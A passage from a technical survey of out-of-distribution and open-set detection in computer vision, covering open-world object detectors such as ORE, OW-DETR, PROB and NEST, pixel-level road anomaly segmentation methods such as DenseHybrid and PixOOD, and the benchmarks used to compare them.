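Grouping can also lower the benchmark result by removing an advantage that has nothing to do with whether an object is known. With Deformable DETR on BDD100K, it reduced AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. About a third of the boxes on the "unknown" images touched the border, compared with under 3% of the known boxes. Boxes at the border tend to score as unusual whatever they contain, so this difference raises the AUROC of a shared ranking.

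### Which layer to read

The choice of layer also matters. Lee and colleagues applied the same distance to each stage of Faster R-CNN and averaged the AUROC over COCO and OpenImages.

| Layer, from first to last | VOC, one ranking | VOC, ranking by group | BDD100K, ranking by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone stage 2 | 72.5% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| Backbone stage 3 | 66.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Backbone stage 4 | 63.5% | 89.7% | 94.9% |
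| Backbone stage 5 (PLUM) | 74.2% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9% | 82.3% | not tested |
| First layer of the box classifier | 54.7% | 60.2% | 88.2% |
| Second layer of the box classifier | 58.5% | 65.0% | 86.6% |
| Logits | 78.0% | 76.9% | 84.1% |

When boxes are ranked by group, AUROC rises through the backbone and drops after it. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the later layers serving only to find and classify the known objects, so training does not push them to preserve what distinguishes an armchair from a vehicle. With one shared ranking, the logits would have looked best on PASCAL-VOC, so a poor comparison between boxes can also lead to the wrong choice of layer.

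Despite the drop, some of the information is evidently still in the later layers, but a Mahalanobis distance uses it badly. Wilson and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 86.1% on PASCAL-VOC against COCO by applying nearest-neighbour distance to the layer just before the logits. PLUM's Mahalanobis distance on that layer reached only 65%, even with ranking by group.

### Testing for differences between datasets

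PLUM's 94.5% for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages probably overstates how well it recognises unknown objects, because it could partly distinguish the two datasets using boxes that contained no object (an AUROC of 73.5%, where 50% is ideal). Its 91.5% against COCO is more credible, because the AUROC for empty boxes was only about five points away from 50%.

SAFE did much worse, differing from 50% by 39 points for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages and by over 43 points in both BDD100K pairings. A plausible explanation is that its network is trained to detect tiny changes to pixels, so it may also detect differences in image processing between datasets.

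A more direct test takes the known and unknown objects from the same dataset. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) trained detectors on PASCAL-VOC and took both kinds of test object from COCO. The table compares the resulting AUROC with the AUROC from the usual setup.

| Method | Known from VOC, unknown from COCO | Both from COCO |
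|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Maximum logit | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| VOS | 87.5% | 74.4% |

VOS's nine-point lead over maximum softmax almost disappeared, and maximum logit overtook VOS. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because VOS rejected known objects in COCO as unfamiliar when they looked different from those in PASCAL-VOC. That would still be a serious fault in a detector that has to work outside its training dataset.

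Lee and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result. When they replaced the known PASCAL-VOC boxes with boxes from COCO, AUROC changed by 0.1 points for VOS and 0.6 for PLUM, but fell by 28.4 for SAFE. They counted only known objects that the detector had labelled correctly, which probably excluded many of the unusual ones, and they used a different selection of COCO images. Either choice could explain the disagreement. The evidence against SAFE is stronger because SAFE failed both the empty-box test and the single-dataset test.

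Caldarella and colleagues suggest learning from objects detected after deployment. People confirm or correct each "known" or "unknown" decision, and a small network trains on the features of those boxes while the detector stays unchanged. In the COCO test, five training sessions reduced the share of unknown objects accepted as known from 40% to 25%, even though their classes had not appeared in the feedback. The improvement depended on a loss that groups the features of known objects together. A network trained only to classify boxes as known or unknown improved by 2.5 points.

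### Objects that never reach the score

Human feedback, like every OOD score, applies only to boxes the detector has already drawn. *FindMeIfYouCan* found that retraining the detector with VOS had only a small effect on how many unknown objects it boxed. With BDD100K as the known data, the share of OpenImages images without a single box fell from 59% to 54%, and the share of COCO images from 45% to 40%. PLUM and SAFE leave the detector unchanged, so they add no boxes.

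Methods that start from the detector's boxes still have this limit even when they use a larger model. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks each label with a separate text-prompted model, but only where the detector has already reported an object.

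## Finding objects the detector was never taught

Open-set object detectors try to draw boxes around objects from classes they have no labels for and mark them "unknown". Training these detectors is hard because nobody can annotate examples of every class that might appear. Each method therefore uses a substitute for those annotations, and the choice of substitute affects which unknown objects it finds.

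*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) defined the task that most of this work follows. An open-world detector must first find unknown objects so that it can learn their classes once people have labelled them.

### Pseudo-labels from confident proposals

Joseph and colleagues built their detector, ORE, on Faster R-CNN. During training, ORE selects a fixed number of the highest-scoring proposals, ranked by objectness, from those that overlap no annotated object. It uses them as examples of an extra class, "unknown". Researchers call such machine-made labels pseudo-labels. An unannotated armchair with a high score, for instance, becomes an example of "unknown" instead of background.

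ORE also groups features by class. Each class, including "unknown", has a prototype, a running average of its features. For an object of class c with features f, the loss adds one term for each prototype pᵢ:

$$\ell(f,p_i)=\begin{cases}D(f,p_i) & \text{if } i=c\\ \max\{0,\ \Delta-D(f,p_i)\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

D is the distance and Δ the separation training aims for. With Δ = 10, a car 2 from the vehicle prototype and 7 from the person prototype adds 2 + (10 − 7) = 5 to the loss. Training lowers the loss by moving the car towards the vehicle prototype and away from the person prototype.

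At test time, ORE computes each box's energy and compares it with two Weibull curves, one fitted to known objects and one to unknown objects. Fitting the second curve requires labelled unknown objects, which an open-set detector isn't supposed to have. Much of ORE's benefit depended on this step. Plain Faster R-CNN gave unknown objects a known label 13,396 times, while ORE did so 8,234 times with the energy step and 12,064 times without it. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also kept training on the images with labelled unknowns. Without that extra training, its mAP on known classes fell from 58.5% to 54.0%, and it marked many known objects as unknown.

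The pseudo-labels are themselves biased, because the proposal network learned what an object is from the known classes. Heo, Park and Park (2026) observe in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* that such labels often mark parts of known objects or plain background. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing the Unknown* that pseudo-labels can only cover unknown classes that appear in the training images.

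Because its number of pseudo-labels is fixed, ORE also picks boxes from images that contain no unknown objects. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues, 2022) instead picks only boxes that score at least one standard deviation above the mean score of boxes on annotated objects. If that mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.08, the threshold is 0.88. This should exclude a lot of background, but it probably also excludes unknown objects that look less object-like than a typical car.

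### Pseudo-labels from attention

OW-DETR (2022) uses a transformer-based detector, which has no region proposal network. It labels as "unknown" a fixed number of predicted boxes that match no annotation, choosing those where the backbone's feature map is most strongly activated. A chosen box could contain an unknown object such as an armchair, but it could also contain a patterned wall or only the front of a car, which is a known class.

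Ammar and colleagues improved the choice of regions in OW-DETR++ by using DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. OW-DETR++ groups similar parts of the image and discards the largest group as probable background. From the rest, it keeps regions with above-average attention, though there may be none. On their test with PASCAL-VOC classes as known and the other COCO classes as unknown, recall of unknown objects rose from 13.4% to 36.0%, and the number of unknown objects given a known label fell from 41,643 to 13,470. The background rule could wrongly discard an unknown object that fills most of the picture, since that object could be the largest group.

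### Objectness as a separate score

PROB (2023) is trained without examples of "unknown". According to *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), PROB models objectness with a Gaussian over query features, where each query is a slot that can produce one box. It learns this from the annotated known objects. The detector can then treat a box as unknown if it probably contains an object but fits no known class. PROB is biased towards unknown objects whose features resemble those of known objects in general.

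OrthogonalDet (2024) explicitly separates objectness from class. It computes objectness from the length of a box's feature vector and class probabilities from its direction, then multiplies the two. If the armchair has an objectness of 0.9 and a 60% probability of "unknown", its final score for "unknown" is 0.54. A patch of road with the same class probabilities but an objectness of 0.05 scores only 0.03. OrthogonalDet still trains its "unknown" output on pseudo-labels, so it is still affected by their bias.

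### Proposals learned without classification

To stop unmarked armchairs from teaching the proposal network to reject armchairs, Zhou and colleagues replace its object-or-background classification with two measurements of how well a box is placed. Centreness c is high when the box's starting point is near the middle of an object, and b is the predicted IoU between the box and the object. The objectness score is their geometric mean:

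$$s=\sqrt{c\,b}$$

A box with c = 0.9 and b = 0.4 scores 0.6. The centreness part learns only from boxes that overlap annotated objects, so it never uses the unmarked armchair as a counterexample. It learns the outline and position of known objects, which should carry over to anything compact with a clear edge, including a poster or a wheel.

These proposals have no class, so Zhou and colleagues add a second network that measures each box's distance to the prototypes of the known classes. A box too far from every prototype is classed as unknown. On their robotic grasping benchmark, the new proposals alone gave an AP of zero for unknown objects, because the detector had no way to label them. AP was 37.3% with the prototypes alone and 49.3% with both.

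### Compact classes with room between them

OpenDet, the detector from *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, focuses on labelling. It pulls the features of each known class into a compact cluster, leaving more empty space where unknown objects might fall. It also adds an "unknown" output, which it trains on known objects by removing the logit of the correct class and training the "unknown" logit to be the highest of those that remain.

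Suppose a car has logits of 6 for vehicle, 1 for person and 0 for unknown, leaving out background for simplicity. Without the vehicle logit, "unknown" gets a probability of 27%, for a log loss of 1.31. Raising the "unknown" logit to 3 increases the probability to 88% and cuts the loss to 0.13, while "vehicle" is still by far the most likely class when its logit is put back. "Unknown" becomes the second most likely class for every known object, and it should rank first when an armchair produces only a weak vehicle logit.

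The method assumes that unknown objects land between the clusters, but near unknowns may land inside one. Lv and colleagues give the example of a detector that distinguishes people from cats by counting legs, which would place a horse among the cats because it has four. OpenDet also does little to find additional objects. In Zhou and colleagues' test with 60 unknown COCO classes, it recalled 12.8% of the unknown objects, compared with 31.9% for their own detector. The two were about equally accurate on known classes.

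### Good boxes thrown away

Zhang and colleagues found another reason for low recall. They followed 15,704 unknown objects through a detector with an extra output for "not known", which covered both unknown objects and background. For 61% of the objects, the detector produced a well-placed box with the correct label and then discarded it. It kept only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and background scored higher on "not known" than unknown objects did. Only 0.5% of the unknown objects remained in the output.

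Reversing the order, so that boxes with a *lower* "not known" score came first, raised recall to 37.6%. Their detector, NEST, instead ranks boxes by their IoU with an object, as predicted by a small branch. The branch learns only from boxes whose IoU with an annotated object is above 0.3, much like Zhou and colleagues' centreness. This raised recall to 43.5%, and mAP on the known classes stayed within a point of that of a detector without any "unknown" output. At least in this design, many of the missing boxes were lost only at the last step.

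### From 5% to 65% recall

Detectors are usually compared on the first task of Joseph and colleagues' benchmark, where they learn the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes and the other 60 COCO classes are unknown. Besides the methods above, the table includes O1O, which groups the known classes and looks for the odd one out; OWOBJ, which adds pseudo-labels to PROB; and DEUS, Heo and colleagues' detector.

| Method | Year | Unknown recall | Known mAP |
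|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 2021 | 4.9% | 56.0% |
| OW-DETR | 2022 | 7.5% | 59.2% |
| PROB | 2023 | 19.4% | 59.5% |
| PROB, corrected annotations | rerun | 28.3% | 66.4% |
| OrthogonalDet | 2024 | 24.6% | 61.3% |
| OrthogonalDet, corrected annotations | rerun | 36.3% | 65.1% |
| O1O | 2024 | 49.3% | 65.1% |
| OWOBJ | 2025 | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| DEUS | 2026 | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| NEST | 2026 | 43.5% | 62.4% |

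Lv and colleagues also report a significant improvement in recall of unknown objects. A language model first lists attributes that known classes share, such as legs or wheels, and their detector then looks for those attributes.

Recall has clearly improved without hurting performance on the known classes. But the rows are less comparable than they look, because the benchmark contained duplicated annotations. Correcting them coincided with a rise of nine points in PROB's recall and seven in its mAP, even though the method was the same.

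The number of boxes matters even more, because a detector can raise its recall just by drawing more. Most methods keep 100 boxes per image. Zhang and colleagues left DEUS out of their comparison because it appears to keep a variable number. CROWD, another recent method, also appears to keep a variable number, and its released code allows up to 10,000.

DEUS trains the features of known objects to match one set of fixed directions in feature space and those of pseudo-labelled unknowns to match another, with background in between. Adding this component raised recall from 36.8% to 65.1% in Heo and colleagues' set-up. The component probably helps, though it may also have increased the number of "unknown" boxes.

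NEST benefits from the same effect within its 100 boxes. On a version of the benchmark with randomly ordered classes, NEST recalled 42.5% of unknown objects, while OrthogonalDet recalled 14.4%. When Zhang and colleagues limited NEST to as many "unknown" boxes as OrthogonalDet, about 12 per image, its recall fell to 20.7%, so more than three quarters of its lead came from the extra boxes.

### What counts as an object?

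Counting how many of those extra boxes are mistakes requires first deciding what the detector should find. Hosoya and colleagues argue that the task is ill-posed for this reason. A detector, unlike an image classifier, has to decide which parts of the image deserve a label. Annotations define this for known classes, but there is no equivalent for unknown classes, so it is unclear whether the detector should box a wheel, a shadow, a poster or the person pictured on the poster.

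Asking the detector to find every object doesn't help, because what counts as an object depends on the application. A garage might want separate boxes for wheels and headlights, while a driver-assistance system usually needs one box for the whole car. Hosoya and colleagues don't raise this objection to the older, narrower task of detecting known objects without being misled by unknown ones.

Their solution is to fix a super-class in advance and count only new classes inside it as unknown. For example, an app that recognises some animal species should box other animals as "unknown" and ignore furniture. Evaluators can then annotate all the targets and use average precision, which penalises false boxes.

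Hosoya and colleagues compared three published methods with a simple rule applied to ordinary detectors. The rule divides a box's highest class score by its second highest and labels the box unknown if the ratio is below a threshold. The armchair that Faster R-CNN scored 45% for vehicle and 5% for person has a ratio of 9, so it would be unknown at the threshold of 15 used for animals and vehicles, but known at the threshold of 3 used for birds and traffic signs. The table gives the average precision for unknown objects, averaged over the class splits. FCOS is a one-stage detector.

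| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| VOS | 6.1% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% | 9.9% |
| Faster R-CNN with ratio rule | 34.2% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS with ratio rule | 41.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 4.4% |

The simple rule beat all three methods on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet did best on birds and traffic signs. VOS is at some disadvantage here because it provides no score for ranking "unknown" boxes, so Hosoya and colleagues had to rank them by its energy. None of the detectors is close to reliable, even with the targets clearly defined.

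The narrower definition has a cost. If the super-class is "vehicle", an armchair in the road is not a target at all.

### A hierarchy of road objects

Ammar and colleagues accept the super-class idea but object that a real scene contains several super-classes at once. Their benchmark, OpenImagesRoad, has 228,153 images and a hierarchy of classes. Within each super-class, the more common half of the classes count as known if they have at least 60 examples, and the rest are unknown. This gives 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Ammar and colleagues removed object parts and clothing, and kept every image with an unknown object out of the training set.

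The hierarchy defines what counts as an unknown object, but only by excluding some objects. To get road scenes, Ammar and colleagues removed any image that contained indoor objects, including furniture, so the armchair in the road is missing from this benchmark too.

They also report AP with all class labels ignored, which measures only how well a detector places and ranks its boxes. These are the results on images that contain only unknown objects.

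| Method | Unknown recall | AP for "unknown" | AP ignoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 82.3% | 45.4% | 32.5% |
| OW-DETR | 39.1% | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| OW-DETR++ | 84.7% | 9.0% | 56.4% |

OpenDet and OW-DETR++ have nearly equal recall, but AP shows that OpenDet is much better at labelling unknown objects and OW-DETR++ at locating them. OpenDet often draws two boxes on the same object, one labelled as a known class and the other as unknown, which lowers its AP when labels are ignored. On the full test set, which also contains known objects, the AP for "unknown" drops to 9.3% for OpenDet and 3.1% for OW-DETR++.

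A hierarchy of classes can also make a detector's output for unknown objects more useful. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) counts a prediction as unknown if it stops at a general category, such as "animal", without reaching a specific class. NEST assigns categories in a separate step. With 60 known and 20 unknown COCO classes, NEST chose the right category for 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found, which is 26.7% of all unknown objects.

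### Unknown objects in real applications

In *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zohar, Lozano and colleagues (2023) object to the COCO-based benchmark for another reason. Its "unknown" objects include everyday things, such as benches and giraffes, that large pretrained models have almost certainly seen. On that benchmark, a text-prompted detector found 69% of the unknown objects when given only the prompt "object", and 79% when a language model suggested likely names.

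Zohar and colleagues built a benchmark from five applications: underwater photographs, aerial images, a video game, brain surgery and X-rays of hands. In each, the more common half of the classes are known and the rest are unknown. Because all the classes in a dataset belong to the same application, they consider the targets well enough defined to measure average precision instead of recall.

The same detectors did badly. With suggested names, the larger model averaged an AP of 10.4% on unknown objects, and giving it the true names of the hidden classes raised this only to 10.6%. AP and recall aren't directly comparable, but mAP on the known classes fell from about 66% on the COCO-based benchmark to about 9%, so the difficulty was partly due to the unfamiliar kind of image.

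Zohar and colleagues' own method, FOMO, starts with a list of attributes from a language model, such as a tapered body or fins, and keeps those that help to recognise the known classes. An unknown object should match at least one attribute without matching any known class:

$$p_{\text{unknown}}=\Big(1-\max_{\text{class}}p\Big)\times\max_{\text{attribute}}p$$

If a stingray matches "has fins" at 0.8 and its most likely known class, shark, has a probability of 0.4, its score is (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.48. A rock that matches no attribute scores low, even if it looks nothing like a shark, because FOMO is designed to find only objects related to the known classes.

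FOMO averaged 15.2% on unknown objects, ranging from 6.0% on aerial images to 30.4% on the video game. Zohar and colleagues call this a threefold improvement, but they compare it with a baseline that learned the known classes from example images and scored 5.0%. FOMO scored about 50% higher than the detector with suggested names, and it had up to 100 examples of each known class, while that detector had none.

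## Scoring every pixel in a street scene

A segmentation network assigns a known class to every pixel, including those of an armchair that a detector could leave out of its output. Every pixel can also receive an OOD score. The main difficulty is that the image has millions of ordinary pixels, and false alarms on a small share of them can outnumber the armchair's pixels.

### From logits to a score map

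The network outputs one map of logits per class. Most of the methods below train on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes with 19 classes and images of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. For each image, the network therefore computes 19 logits at each of about 2.1 million pixels and assigns each pixel the class with the highest logit.

Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy need only the logits, so they work on a pixel just as they do on a whole image. Computing one of these scores at every pixel gives a score map, in which an unknown object should stand out as a bright patch. The system then applies a threshold to turn the map into a mask and replaces the known labels inside the mask with "unknown".

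*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested maximum softmax probability and maximum logit on photographs of small obstacles lying on roads, and both did poorly. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 87%, which would be respectable for images or boxes, but an AP of only 6%, because obstacle pixels are so rare. Maximum logit was better, with an AUROC of 92% and an AP of 19%. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the best methods for images did not necessarily give the best scores for pixels.

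Apart from rarity, borders between classes also cause false alarms. Pixels between a car and the road are hard to assign to either, so they score high although both classes are known. Classes also differ in the typical size of their logits. A pixel wrongly labelled "road" can have a larger maximum logit than one correctly labelled "train", and a threshold shared by all classes then flags the correct train pixel before the wrong road pixel. Texture causes errors too. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows ordinary sky and vegetation receiving high scores because of clouds or unusual colours.

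### Standardized max logits

Jung and colleagues correct for class differences without retraining the network. They run it on the training images and, for each class c, compute the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the maximum logit over all pixels that it assigns to c. For a new pixel with maximum logit L and predicted class ŷ, the OOD score is

$$S_{\text{SML}}=-\frac{L-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

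Suppose the maximum logit has a mean of 20 for road pixels and 10 for person pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An armchair pixel labelled "road" has a maximum logit of 14, and a real person's pixel has 11. The person looks more unknown because its maximum logit is lower. Standardising each logit by its class's mean and standard deviation, then flipping the sign so that higher means more unknown, gives the armchair a score of 3 and the person −0.5. The armchair now correctly ranks as more unknown.

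The boundary correction replaces doubtful scores with those of nearby pixels:

1. Mark every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in predicted class as a boundary pixel.
2. Give each boundary pixel the average score of the non-boundary pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it, if there are any.
3. Narrow the boundary by 2 pixels and repeat, for four rounds in total, so that scores spread inwards from both sides.
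4. Smooth the whole map with a weighted average that samples pixels up to 18 away in each direction.

On the obstacle photographs, standardisation alone raised AP from 19% to 28% and cut FPR95 from 38% to 15%. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels flagged when 95% of obstacle pixels are found. The boundary correction and smoothing raised AP further, to 37%. The same two steps lowered AP slightly when applied to the raw maximum logit, because averaging logits across classes mixes values with different meanings. Jung and colleagues note that smoothing might erase obstacles small enough to look like noise. The gain was much smaller on a more varied set of web photographs, where AP rose from 24% to 26%.

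### Training with outliers

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts methods by whether the segmentation network stays frozen and whether training includes outliers. Standardized max logits uses a frozen network and no outliers. Much of the later progress came from updating the network and training with outliers.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, applied outlier exposure to pixels. They mixed whole COCO photographs that contained no Cityscapes classes with the street scenes, about one photograph for every ten scenes. Like the loss for whole images, their loss encourages a high probability for the correct class at normal pixels and equal probabilities for all classes at outlier pixels. Equal probabilities give the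 highest possible entropy, so entropy serves as the OOD score.

Entropy is also less likely than maximum softmax to flag pixels on the boundary between two known classes as unknown. With 19 classes, a pixel split evenly between car and road has an entropy of ln 2, only 24% of the maximum of ln 19. One published illustration sets the threshold at 70% of the maximum, which a pixel reaches only if its probability is spread over about eight classes or more.

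Training for high entropy also produces false alarms, so a second step uses logistic regression to decide whether each connected group of flagged pixels is a real unknown object. The regression uses the group's size and shape, and the mean and variance of several uncertainty measures inside it. Together, the two steps cut detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline. However, an overlap of even one pixel with a labelled object counted as a detection.

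Other methods cut objects out of ordinary photographs and paste them into street scenes, so that a single training image contains both normal and outlier pixels. This resembles the real task more closely, but it may teach the network to recognise pasting. An outlier detection head trained this way had an AP of 97% on a test made of pasted objects and 31% on real obstacles, according to results listed by Jung and colleagues. Most methods find pasted objects easier to detect, so learning to recognise pasting may not explain the whole gap.

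### DenseHybrid: a classifier and a density

*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) combines a classifier with a density model because the two make different errors. The classifier is trained to separate normal pixels from pasted ones and can miss unknown objects that look like neither. The density model estimates how common a pixel's appearance is in the training data, but it can assign high density to things absent from that data.

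The network has an extra output, P_out, for the probability that a pixel is an outlier. For the density, it reuses the logits and treats the sum of their exponentials as an unnormalised density, the same quantity that the energy E is based on. The OOD score is

$$S=\ln P_{\text{out}}-\ln\sum_{k}e^{z_k}=\ln P_{\text{out}}+E$$

Suppose a car pixel has an energy of −8 and an outlier probability of 1%. Its score is −4.6 − 8 = −12.6. An armchair pixel has an energy of −3, but the classifier gives it an outlier probability of only 5% because armchairs look so unlike the pasted objects. Its score is −3.0 − 3 = −6.0, still well above the car's, because its higher energy makes up for the classifier's low probability.

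The training loss has separate terms for normal and pasted pixels:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{\text{normal}}\big[\ln p_y+\ln(1-P_{\text{out}})\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{pasted}}\Big[\ln P_{\text{out}}-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}\Big]$$

The model should give a normal pixel its correct class y and a low outlier probability, and give a pasted pixel a high outlier probability and low logits for every class. The pasted objects come from ADE20k, a collection of labelled everyday scenes.

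On the validation images with real obstacles, the classifier alone had an AP of 43%, the density alone 61% and the combination 64%. The density alone therefore did almost as well as the combination, and the three-point difference is about as large as the variation between training epochs. The combination helped more with pasted objects, raising AP from 54% for the density alone to 60%. DenseHybrid adds only 3 milliseconds per image. It also remained accurate at a distance, with an AP of 91% for obstacles 5 to 10 metres away and 82% at 45 to 50 metres.

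In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) object to outlier training in principle, because choosing stand-ins for unknown objects assumes something about what those objects will look like. They consider this contrary to the meaning of "anomaly".

### The benchmarks

Three families of test data dominate the field.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Area scored |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Small real obstacles, in 1,203 test images | Road region |
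| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | The same kind of obstacle, in 100 public and 275 hidden images with more detailed labels | Whole image except void, or road only |
| Fishyscapes Static | PASCAL-VOC objects pasted into Cityscapes images, 30 public and 1,000 hidden | Whole image except void |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AnomalyTrack | Mostly larger objects anywhere in real photographs | Whole image |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, ObstacleTrack | Small obstacles on the road | Road region |

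Lost and Found uses the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, which removes much of the covariate shift. It covers 37 types of obstacle. Nine objects appear only in the test images (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*). Fishyscapes labels each pixel as an unexpected object, a Cityscapes class or void. Void covers everything else, and evaluators ignore it.

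A method's score can depend heavily on which parts of the image are ignored. One version of PixOOD tests only whether a pixel looks like road or pavement. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, its AP was 94% when only the road area was scored and 10% over the whole image, where it also flags cars and buildings. The AP of a version that models all known classes together fell only from 81% to 69%.

Pixel measures also favour large objects. If an armchair covers 9,900 pixels and a distant box covers 100, a method that finds only the armchair detects 99% of the anomalous pixels but only half of the objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also reports a component F1 score, which compares connected regions instead of pixels and averages the result over several thresholds.

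### How close the benchmarks are to saturation

The table shows results on SegmentMeIfYouCan from comparisons by Grcić and colleagues, Vojíř and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026). RbA and UNO classify whole masks instead of separate pixels. VL-Anomaly, from He and colleagues, compares image features with the names of the known classes. *SAFe*, from Delić, Runtas and colleagues, models the density of features from a frozen network and averages the scores within segments. It is a different method from SAFE, which scores boxes.

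| Method | Year | AnomalyTrack AP | AnomalyTrack F1 | ObstacleTrack AP | ObstacleTrack F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | baseline | 28.0% | not listed | 15.7% | not listed |
| ODIN | 2018 | 33.1% | 5.2% | 22.1% | 9.4% |
| Entropy maximisation | 2020 | 85.5% | 28.7% | 85.1% | 48.5% |
| Standardized max logits | 2021 | 46.8% | not listed | 3.4% | not listed |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | 78.0% | 31.1% | 87.1% | 50.7% |
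| RbA | 2023 | 94.5% | 51.9% | 95.1% | 57.4% |
| UNO | 2024 | 96.3% | 62.6% | 93.2% | 77.7% |
| PixOOD, best version for each track | 2025 | 86.0% | 35.1% | 88.9% | 50.8% |
| VL-Anomaly | 2026 | 95.1% | not listed | 91.0% | not listed |
| SAFe | 2026 | 95.9% | not listed | 95.5% | not listed |

Pixel AP is close to saturated. No 2026 method in the table beats UNO's 2024 result on AnomalyTrack, and SAFe's FPR95 on ObstacleTrack is 0.04%, so further gains there would mean little. Component F1 leaves much more room for improvement. It also changes the ranking, since RbA leads UNO by two points in AP on ObstacleTrack but trails it by 20 in F1. Standardized max logits led comparable methods on Fishyscapes Lost and Found but did worse than plain softmax on ObstacleTrack, so it is risky to judge a method on one dataset.

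Results on newer data show that the task is far from solved. ISSU, a benchmark of Indian roads, tests networks trained on either Indian roads or Cityscapes. When the whole frame was scored on its still images, RbA's AP was 79% after training on Indian roads and 56% after training on Cityscapes, while SAFe's was 59% and 32% respectively. When only obstacles on the road counted, SAFe reached 94% even after training on Cityscapes. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in cluttered surroundings and unfamiliar places, which the older benchmarks contain less of or leave out of the score.

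### PixOOD: prototypes of normal appearance

PixOOD uses no outliers and leaves its main network, DINOv2, frozen. DINOv2 divides the picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each one into a list of 1,024 features. PixOOD then scores each patch in four steps:

1. A small classifier, trained on the known classes, computes a logit for each class.
2. For each class, PixOOD measures the distance from the patch to the nearest of up to 1,000 prototypes. These are typical feature vectors that it learned from the training patches of that class.
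3. The logit and the distance place the patch at a point z on a plane. One Gaussian describes where known patches fall on this plane, and a very wide Gaussian stands in for unknown ones. The ratio r(z) of the two densities measures how well the patch fits.
4. PixOOD converts the ratio into the share F of known training patches that fit no better, and the OOD score is 1 − F.

If only 3% of known patches fit at least as badly as a patch of the armchair, the armchair patch gets a score of 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 would flag it, along with about 5% of known patches from similar scenes.

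Each class needs many prototypes because a class such as "car" includes wheels, windscreens and paint, which look very different. Averaged over three road datasets, AP was 88% with one prototype per class and 95% with 1,000. The classifier's softmax alone gave 74% and the distance alone gave 81%, so the two measurements carry different information.

PixOOD models normality by appearance, so it flags mountains, and convertibles with their roofs down, because Cityscapes contains no examples of them. The convertible is a false alarm caused by covariate shift, but Vojíř and colleagues point out that some applications may want such warnings. Modelling appearance may also explain why the road version transfers well. On ISSU's still images, its AP for obstacles was 93% after training on Indian roads and 92% after training on Cityscapes.

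### Making PixOOD fast enough

The original PixOOD takes 1.2 to 4.7 seconds to process an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels, depending on how finely it interpolates the features. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, July 2026) adapted it for vehicles and trains, with a target of 25 frames per second.

They replaced the large DINOv2 network with its smallest version, but scoring still ran on the main processor and took most of the time. They therefore computed the scores in advance for a grid of 200 × 200 points on each class's plane and stored them on the graphics processor, which then only looks up and interpolates a value. Finally, they compiled the whole system for the hardware, using half-precision numbers. With images reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side, speed rose from 9 to 182 frames per second on a desktop graphics card and from 4 to 75 on an embedded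 computer, not counting the time to load and prepare images.

The small network's headline accuracy on Lost and Found, an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%, comes from a different setting, with full-resolution images and only the road region scored. At 640 pixels, de Martino and colleagues report an AP of 40% and an FPR95 of 37% on railway scenes with artificial obstacles. At 896 pixels, AP was 47% and the embedded computer still ran at 35 frames per second. Nobody has yet shown the high speed and the high accuracy together on the same images.

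When they scored the full Lost and Found frames, AP fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70%. Random scores have an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 0.1% in the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle data, so an AP of 0.2% is close to useless. The drop is far steeper than the one Vojíř and colleagues measured on Fishyscapes for the version that models all classes together. Using separate class models and including normally ignored regions probably both contribute.

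### One threshold for the whole image

AP summarises a score map over many thresholds, and FPR95 uses a single threshold chosen from the ground-truth labels. A working system has to fix its threshold beforehand, and any normal pixel that scores above it is labelled unknown. Jung and colleagues measured how this affects ordinary Cityscapes images, using thresholds at which each method detected 95% of the obstacle pixels in Fishyscapes. Mean IoU over the known classes fell from 80% without a threshold to 69% with standardized max logits, 26% with maximum logit and 19% with maximum softmax.

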